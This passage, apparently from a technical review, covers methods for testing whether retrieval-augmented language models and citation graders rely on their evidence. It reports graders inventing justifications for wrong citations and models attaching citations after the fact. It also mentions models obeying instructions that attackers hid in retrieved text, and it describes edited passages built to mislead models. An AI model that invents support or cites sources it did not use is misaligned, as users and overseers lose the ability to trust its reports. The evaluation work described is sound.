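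The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions or HAGRID, a drop of that size would have halved the base model's rate, so the study could easily have missed an agent that cut the rate by a third. RAGTruth gives a tighter limit because it has more claims. Its interval for Search-R1 rules out an improvement of more than about half a point, although the base rate of 2.9% left little room for improvement.

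The comparison also made the agents answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format, although they had been trained to search repeatedly. They might cite differently when they choose their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer about half of the QAMPARI questions, so its rate covers only the questions it answered.

### One foreign passage among five

Khan and Bhuyan replaced one of the five passages with a passage from another question and planted words in it. They also made the replacement without planting words, which serves as a small wrong-case control on a single item. Across all four models and question sets, the models cited the substituted passage for the claim in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%. Choosing among the five passages at random would have given 20%.

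This looks very different from the policy audits, where the auditor Yoo tested cited the wrong package almost as often as the right one. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference, because Yoo's auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B and all four of Khan and Bhuyan's models are versions of that model.

A better explanation is what was available to cite. In Khan and Bhuyan's test, the foreign passage competed with four passages retrieved for the question, including the one the model had already cited for the claim. In the audits, the auditor could still read the law, but every entry in the package came from another case, so any entry it cited from the package was foreign.

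Other differences support the same explanation. Khan and Bhuyan tested only claims that a model had already made and cited using the original passages, so a suitable passage was normally present. Their prompt allowed the answer "I don't know", while the auditor had to produce findings with evidence. An entry labelled "transparency" can also seem to fit many laws, whereas a passage about the wrong film star fits very few questions. When the fact-checking Tribunals had only other claims' evidence, they sometimes based verdicts on quotations from it, which is another example of what can happen without a competing passage.

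This explanation would be easy to test by replacing two, three, four and then all five passages. If competition is the cause, the citation rate for foreign passages should stay low until no good passages remain. It might stay low even then if the model abstains, as Fasolino's did when given only off-topic passages.

The low rate is encouraging for systems whose searches usually return something relevant, but it is little help in predicting how a system will behave when the whole file is wrong.

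### Does a moved citation mean the answer came from memory?

Wallat and colleagues treat a moved citation as a sign of post-rationalization, but the result has at least two other explanations.

The model may have read the answer in the Ledger article and then chosen a citation by matching words, so that the answer came from the evidence and only the citation was poorly chosen. Or the model may have used the planted words themselves. After the edit, passage 4 did contain "Heath Ledger plays the", and the instructions were to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but say they have not checked a sample of cases by hand to see how often it applies.

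So the planting test shows that wording can determine which passage a model cites. It does not show where the model got the answer.

The number-replacement test by Abbas and colleagues measures the source of the answer more directly. They say their test detects answers produced without the passages, while the test by Wallat and colleagues detects citations attached without support, and that this partly explains why their rates are lower. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the date changed only slightly, about a third of the rate at which citations moved on Natural Questions (14.0%). The comparison is rough because the questions differ and one test covers only numbers, but it suggests that many moved citations belong to answers the model did take from the passages.

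The first version of their test mistakenly left the original number in the passages' titles, so a model that copied the true date from a title appeared to have remembered it. This made one model's apparent rate of answers from memory 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

*How Do LLMs Cite?*, by van Dort and Heuss, examines what happens inside a model when it cites. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for the capital of Uganda. In a second run, the document was about something else. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts controlled whether it added a citation.

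The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal state at the word "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. That state seemed to mark the name as one that also appeared in the document. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that a separate process running alongside answering can determine whether the model cites.

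That conclusion is plausible but not established, because they did not trace how the model produced the answer and so could not check whether the two processes overlap. They also studied one model with one short document at a time. On harder questions with several documents, the model cited exactly the right set only 0.1% of the time, and strengthening the components they had found raised this to only 2.4%.

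Name matching would still explain both of Khan and Bhuyan's results. A passage from another question usually lacks the names in the claim, so the model would ignore it. Planting "Heath Ledger" in the passage supplies the missing name.

### Do automatic graders notice a wrong citation?

A moved citation would do less harm if a checker caught it. Human checking is expensive, so developers increasingly ask a second language model to grade citations. Several studies from 2026 tested such graders on citations the researchers knew were wrong.

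Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from United States court opinions and legal briefs. Many of these citations name a specific page. Verma corrupted them by substituting an unrelated case, substituting another case cited in the same opinion, or changing only the page. The grader read the paragraph containing the citation and the cited page (or the full document if the citation named no page), then decided whether the source supported the claim.

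The table shows how often five of the fourteen model configurations rejected citations in court opinions, as percentages. A good grader has high numbers in the first three columns and a low number in the last.

| Grader | Unrelated case | Another case from the same opinion | Right case, wrong page | Valid citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 |
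| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 |

Across all fourteen configurations and both kinds of document, graders caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but it also rejected a third of the valid citations. The share of wrong pages caught exceeded the share of valid citations rejected by 26 points for GPT-4o and 47 for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 was much better at telling the two apart.

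GPT-5 missed some obvious errors. One citation, for a quotation about judging statements in context, pointed to page 364. Verma changed it to page 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and falsely claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar. It invented a justification like this for about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. Among the missed errors where the claim contained a direct quotation, 92% of the cited pages lacked the quoted words, so a simple text search would have flagged them.

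Verma then told the graders to check quotations and to require support on the page itself. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 51.5% of wrong pages in opinions, up from 36.5%, while its false alarms (rejections of valid citations) rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's catch rate rose from 59.2% to 77.9%, but its false alarms tripled to 36.4%. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical without making them more selective. This slightly understates the improvement, since the catch rate for opinions rose by more than the false alarm rate in thirteen of the fourteen configurations.

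The true catch rates may be slightly higher than reported, because some of the new pages may have supported the claim by chance. Legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The graders are no longer the newest models.

These results suggest that, in a wrong-case control, an automatic grader will reject most citations to evidence from a random donor case. The grader is much less reliable when the donor's evidence comes from the same document, or when a model cites the wrong item in the right file.

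Other studies found the same weakness in detecting missing support. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The best model reached 97% accuracy, but models were worse at detecting that a decision did not contain a claim than that it contradicted one.

Graders also have trouble with claims that are stronger than their source. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) uses 198 pairs of claims to test this. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one matches it and the other overstates it, for example by extending its scope or making a number more precise. Four model graders failed to score the accurate claim higher in 47.2% of comparisons, while simple measures of shared words and names failed in only 33% to 36%. Asking the graders explicitly about the strength of the evidence reduced their failure rate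 to 24.5%.

### Citations to replaced documents

A citation can also point to a document that supports the statement but is no longer in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests whether graders notice this, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The grader saw an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both versions. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements.

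With a correct record, the graders caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each grader caught:

| Grader | No record | Record line: "in force" | Record line: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
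|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The graders saw both standards each time, so they evidently gave the record line more weight than evidence that most of them could otherwise use. Trusting an official record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps, but a grader that does so is little more useful than looking up the document in the record.

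With the warning, three graders again caught most of the bad citations they had missed with the incomplete record, but false alarms also returned. Without a record, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of 48 citations to standards that later documents had amended but not replaced. It wrongly rejected none with the incomplete record, and 8 again when the warning was added. The graders seem to have switched between trusting the record and trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other.

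A pilot test shows why valid citations are needed for comparison. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that cited the same standards for dates when they were in force, so it was objecting to almost any old document.

Shah and colleagues also tested graders on replaced clauses in Indian rules for rooftop solar power, which are closer to the contracts and regulations that many evidence-citing models handle. With both versions of the clause in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the replacement in 34 of 42 cases, and the six other models did so in 0 to 19. These figures are unreliable because the AI-drafted answer key failed the researchers' own checks. Human reviewers disagreed with the key's outcome in 18 of 60 candidate cases. The researchers dropped those cases, but when they checked some of the supposedly correct answers, they judged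 only 57% to be correct.

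## When does the control mislead, and which other tests help?

After a wrong-case control, unchanged accuracy does not prove that the model ignored its evidence, and a drop in accuracy does not prove that the model used it.

### When accuracy does not fall

Suppose a tenant's lease requires two months' notice, which is also the usual period. Given the right lease, the system uses clause 14 to answer "two months". Given another tenant's lease, it detects the wrong name, ignores the document and answers with the usual period. Both answers are the same, but only the first came from the lease.

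A model that can answer without the passage may still rely on the passage when it is present. This may well be common, since Abbas and colleagues found that a model usually followed the passage even when it could give the value without it.

The case description may also contain the answer. If the tenant writes, "My landlord says I have to give two months' notice, is that right?", a system can agree without reading any lease, and the swap can't show whether it did that or checked clause 14 first. Yoo's auditor was in a similar position, because the law stayed in the prompt. An evaluator can search the questions for the answer and remove it, much as Caglayan and colleagues hid parts of the captions in their translation test.

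### When accuracy falls

Wrong-case material can make a model fail at something it could do with no evidence. Suppose a tenant writes that the rent is 900 a month and asks what two months' rent comes to. The system answers 1,800 with the right lease and also with no lease. When it is given another tenant's lease instead, with a rent of 1,200, it answers 2,400. Swapping the leases lowers accuracy even though the system didn't need the right lease to answer correctly.

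A no-evidence condition would reveal the problem here. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a finer test for questions a model got wrong after searching the web. The researchers first gave the model only the pages known to contain the answer. If it was still wrong, they classed the failure as misinterpretation. If it was right, they gave it the original search results followed by the same pages, and classed a wrong answer as distraction.

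Accuracy also falls if the model detects the mismatch and abstains, as Fasolino's model did in every run. Suppose a system answers questions about notice periods from memory, but only if the attached lease has the tenant's name on it. With the right lease, it answers "two months" and cites clause 14, which it hasn't used. It abstains when given the wrong lease, so the lease affects whether the system answers, but clause 14 doesn't influence the answer.

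Counting abstentions separately shows why accuracy fell, but not where the matched answer came from. For that, the evaluator can edit the tenant's own lease so that clause 14 requires five months:

| How the system works | Own lease | Another tenant's lease | Own lease, edited to five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the lease, but gives the usual period if the name is wrong | two months | two months | five months |
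| Repeats the figure in the question | two months | two months | two months |
| Gives the usual period, but only if the name is right | two months | abstains | two months |
| Reads the lease, but abstains if the name is wrong | two months | abstains | five months |

The wrong-case control can't distinguish the first system from the second, or the third from the fourth. The edit distinguishes both pairs.

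### The objection that swaps create unnatural cases

Statisticians have a broader objection to swapping inputs. A common way to measure how much a prediction model relies on one input, such as a patient's age, is to shuffle that input among the rows of a dataset:

importance = average error with the input shuffled − average error with the input intact.

This is the correspondence effect, measured in errors instead of correct answers. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) objects that shuffling creates combinations that don't appear in the model's training data. If the data include gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children. The model has to extrapolate to such cases, so the score partly measures how it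 extrapolates.

Hooker and Mentch showed this with simulated data. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, five of which had the same weight. When two of those five were strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks made them look more important than the other three, and often more important than an input with a 20% higher weight. Linear models kept the right order, because the true relationship was linear and they extrapolated it correctly.

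A wrong-case prompt also pairs a question with evidence that rarely accompanies it. For example, few people ask about their own tenancy and attach someone else's lease. Unlike a random forest, a language model can point out the mismatch. If it does, the result reflects its response to the mismatch.

Search programs do return the wrong file, so the control realistically tests how the model responds when they do. The objection is more serious if the evaluator wants to know how the model uses the right file, because its behaviour with the wrong one may be a poor guide.

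Hooker and Mentch suggest two main remedies. One is to retrain the model with the input removed or shuffled, which is rarely possible with a commercial language model. The other is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given the other inputs. For leases, this means choosing similar donors, because a lease from the same landlord for the same kind of flat makes a much less unusual prompt.

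The cost is that a similar replacement preserves part of the information. Hooker and Mentch's formulas for linear models make it possible to calculate how much. If two normally distributed inputs have correlation ρ, restricting the shuffle in this way multiplies the importance score by

1 − ρ².

With ρ = 0.9 this is 0.19, so the input loses 81% of its score even though its weight in the model hasn't changed. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the restricted score as the importance of an input's unique information. A swap between similar leases likewise measures only what this lease adds beyond the typical content of such leases, and the donor lease may well have the same notice period.

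*CUE-R* found little difference between donors in a small experiment. The researchers replaced one of five passages with a random one, the one most similar to the question, or the one most similar to the replaced passage. None of the replacements was a supporting passage. Correctness was 35.4% in all three conditions, each with about 99 questions. Overlap with the reference answer was slightly higher when the replacement was chosen for similarity to the replaced passage (0.416, against 0.394 for the other two). The paper suggests that such passages may preserve some useful context, but the difference is too small to establish that. The benchmark supplies a fixed set of candidate paragraphs with each question. If the random replacements came from that set, they may also have been fairly similar to the question or the replaced passage.

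### Removing, replacing or duplicating one passage

The main experiment in *CUE-R* compares three changes to a single passage. Where possible, the researchers chose a passage that the model reported using and that the benchmark listed as supporting the answer. They then removed it, replaced it with a related passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

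| Model and question set | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA (200 questions) | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA (100 questions) | 54.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA (100 questions) | 69.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |

Removing a passage shows whether the model needed it, given everything else in the prompt. Replacing it also shows whether the new text does harm. Removal and replacement had nearly the same effect here, so most of the loss came from the missing information. These results apply to passages that the researchers expected to matter, and a typical cited passage might matter less.

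Removing one passage, like removing all of them, lowers the grounding score partly because of how the score is defined. For Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, the score fell to 0.392, but the removed passage was usually one that counted as support.

Duplicating a passage adds no information, so it tests whether repetition or position affects the model. Duplication hardly changed correctness, but the paper reports a statistically significant average "trace divergence" of 0.074. This score combines changes in the passages the model reported using, its answer and its stated confidence. It can't be negative and is zero only if nothing changes, so random variation alone would make the average positive. A difference from zero is therefore weak evidence that duplication affected the model. It would be better to compare the average with the score from a second run of the original prompt.

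Removing one passage at a time can miss evidence the model uses if another passage supports the same answer. For 51 questions with at least two supporting passages, the researchers removed two of those passages separately and then together. In seven of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. One question required the model to identify a book series, and the prompt contained articles about *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model gave the same answer with either article missing, but named a different series when both were missing.

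### Removing many combinations of sentences

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 98 sentences have 2⁹⁸ subsets. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore test a random sample, an approach called context ablation:

1. The model writes a response from the full set of sentences.
2. The evaluator removes a random selection of sentences, usually about half, and calculates how likely the model now is to produce the same response. In one example, 32 such selections were enough for 98 sentences.
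3. A simple formula estimates how much each sentence contributed.

If p is the probability of the original response, and vᵢ is 1 when sentence i is present and 0 when it is absent, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here d is the number of sentences, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the score for sentence i. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because only a few sentences usually matter for any one statement. In tests where the model obeyed an instruction that attackers had hidden in the text, the method ranked that instruction as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

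Testing random combinations of sentences handles redundant evidence better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the answer. Removing only one changes nothing, so both appear useless. In random combinations, each sentence makes a difference whenever the other is absent, which is half the time, so each is credited with about half of the full effect.

However, no selection removes the model's memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a statement from memory should have no source in the text. But a statement without an identifiable source may still have come from the text, because the model might have used memory only when the relevant sentence was missing. Concluding that such a statement came from memory repeats the first faulty inference.

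Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply similar tests to the sentences a model actually cites. If s is a statement, C the full text and E the cited sentences, they calculate two scores:

- **Necessity** = log p(s | C) − log p(s | C without E)
- **Sufficiency** = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C)

In an invented example, the model gives the statement a probability of 0.8 with the full text, 0.1 without the cited sentences and 0.6 with those sentences alone. Necessity is log(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 2.08 and sufficiency is log(0.6 / 0.8) ≈ −0.29. The sum is about 1.79, so the model depends heavily on the cited sentences but benefits slightly from the rest of the text.

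Chuang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model propose ten sets of citations for each statement, and they kept the set whose scores on the two tests had the highest sum. This raised a combined measure of citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Extra training based on the same two tests raised it to 79.1. A language model judged only whether the citations supported the statements, so the improvement suggests that sentences that influence the model's statements also tend to support them. It doesn't directly measure whether the citations became more faithful.

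The same paper compares citations a model writes with citations calculated from influence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7 when it wrote its own citations and 68.9 when ContextCite chose them, using 256 random selections. Some of that gap may come from difficulty with the citation format. Both methods need the probabilities a model assigns to words, which some commercial providers don't reveal.

### Editing the evidence to support another answer

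Removing the evidence tests only whether the original answer becomes less likely. Editing the evidence to support a different answer tests whether the model switches to that particular answer, which is much less likely to happen by accident.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, used such edits to test on-policy distillation. In this kind of training, a small model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model shows which words it would have preferred at each step. The student was Qwen3-4B and the questions were about scientific papers. Besides the original document, the researchers prepared four altered versions:

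- **An answer-changing edit.** They changed one fact and updated every mention that depended on it.
- **A paraphrase.** They reworded the document and kept its meaning, to test whether rewriting alone affected the answer.
- **A deletion.** They removed the necessary evidence, so the model should abstain.
- **An irrelevant insertion.** They added unrelated text of matched length, to test for distraction.

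They also tried a version of the training in which every question came with two documents that supported different answers. A model can't satisfy both documents by giving one memorized answer. The results on the larger question set, QASPER, are percentages:

| | Before training | Standard distillation | Paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original | 49.0 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Correct with the paraphrase | 48.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
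| Correct with the answer-changing edit | 44.5 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Kept the original answer after the edit | 20.1 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Abstained after the deletion | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Claims supported by the document | 69.8 | 57.0 | 65.4 |

Standard distillation improved accuracy on the original documents and their paraphrases, and most of the improvement remained when the documents contained irrelevant insertions. But the trained model followed the answer-changing edits less often, and it answered more often when the evidence was missing. An evaluator who used only the first three kinds of document would have concluded that the training worked.

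Xu and colleagues call the behaviour in the fourth row "evidence bypass". They calculate its rate only over questions that the model answered correctly with the original document, and that set differs between models. As a share of all questions, evidence bypass rose from about 10% (0.490 × 0.201) to 19% (0.524 × 0.358), so the changing denominator does not fully explain the increase.

Bypass depended strongly on how much the student preferred the original answer before distillation, measured with no document in the prompt. Standard distillation raised bypass by about 5 points, to 17%, in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference, and by 20 points, to 49%, in the quarter with the strongest. The training seems to have made the student more likely to give answers it already favoured.

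The student models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Distillation also doesn't always have this effect. When the teacher's input marked the exact passage that determined the answer, accuracy on the original documents rose to 60.6% and bypass fell to 14.8%, though in ordinary use nobody would have marked that passage in advance.

### Should the model follow the edit?

Xu and colleagues treat keeping the original answer as a failure. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, treat changing it as the failure, because their edits make true documents false. For each question they prepared a clean passage and an edited one that supported a specific wrong answer. They then measured the misleading rate:

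misleading rate = (questions where the model gives the planted wrong answer) / (questions it answered correctly with no evidence).

They compared two instructions. The strict one made the documents the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the soft one let the model overrule them with its own knowledge. These are averages for four of the fifteen systems on a set of trivia questions, as percentages:

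| Model | Clean accuracy, strict | Misleading rate, strict | Clean accuracy, soft | Misleading rate, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 20.3 | 93.6 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 15.9 | 93.5 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.0 | 38.3 | 76.8 | 26.0 |
| Search-R1 | 83.0 | 49.6 | 84.2 | 41.3 |

The strict instruction raised the misleading rate for every system. The average increase was between 10.9 and 13.5 points across three question sets. A rise is unsurprising because the instruction asked the models to trust the documents, but the stronger models still mostly kept the right answer.

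Whether a low misleading rate is good depends on the document. A model should reject a false claim in a trivia article, but it should not reject an unusual notice period in a lease just because most leases use a different one. For contracts and patient records, the evaluator will normally want the model to follow the edited text.

Evaluators need the clean condition to show how well the model does with ordinary evidence, but they can't subtract clean accuracy from the misleading rate. Clean accuracy covers all the questions, while the misleading rate covers only those the model answered correctly without evidence. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without evidence and adopts the planted error in 12 of those 60, its misleading rate is 20%, but those 12 are only 12% of all the questions. The misleading rate also leaves out any other mistakes the model makes. Evaluators have to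 compare the clean and edited results question by question to count how often the edit turned a right answer into the planted wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues did this in a separate test of 500 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. The strict instruction increased the misleading rate by 14.0 and 9.7 points and did not clearly help the models correct their earlier mistakes when the evidence was right.

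Edits also need checking. Human annotators reviewed 1,000 of the edited passages, and 88.1% met every requirement, such as reading fluently and no longer revealing the original answer. Using only the passages that met them all slightly increased the average effect of the instructions, from 12.3 to 12.8 points. A wrong-case control avoids the risk of faulty edits because its substitute documents are genuine.

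The result also depends on how believable the edit is. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early test of this, gave six models altered documents on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. It multiplied some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly, substantially or comically, so that "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". When the model had been right from memory and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time.

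The models followed an edit less often when it was further from the truth, and also when they had been more confident in their own answer. For each 10-point increase in the probability of its own answer, a model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. These models are old, but the pattern fits the later results from Abbas and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues.

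An absurd edit to a well-known fact will make a model look less dependent on its evidence than it is in ordinary use. It seems best to choose plausible edits to facts the model can't already know, such as changing an invented tenant's notice period from two months to three. Even then, the result applies only to the edited fact, because a model that uses its evidence for notice periods might not use it for the rules on pets.

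### Choosing the conditions

None of these tests replaces the others, but few evaluators need all of them. The table gives the smallest useful set for each question.

| Question | Conditions | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model answer without the evidence? | No evidence | The instruction must allow answers from memory |
| Does accuracy depend on having the right case's evidence? | Matched; wrong-case | Count abstentions separately, and check for donors that are right by chance |
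| How much of the benefit would any case's evidence produce? | Matched; wrong-case; no evidence | The no-evidence prompt may need a different instruction |
| Does the model cite evidence from the wrong case as readily as its own? | Matched; wrong-case | Record the answer and its citations together |
| Does the answer follow what the evidence states? | Matched; answer-changing edit; paraphrase | Use plausible edits, and facts the model doesn't know |
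| Does the answer depend on one particular passage? | Matched; passage removed | Another passage or memory may take its place |
| Do two passages back each other up? | Matched; each removed; both removed | Memory may still be a third source |
| Does other material distract the model? | Passage with the answer alone; same passage with other material | The position of the passage may matter |
| Does the model abstain when the evidence is missing? | Matched; necessary evidence deleted | It may also abstain when the evidence is there |
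| Does false evidence replace correct answers? | No evidence; clean; edited | Compare the same questions throughout |
| Can wording alone move a citation, as in the planting test? | Matched; words from the answer planted; unrelated words planted | The model may have used the planted words |
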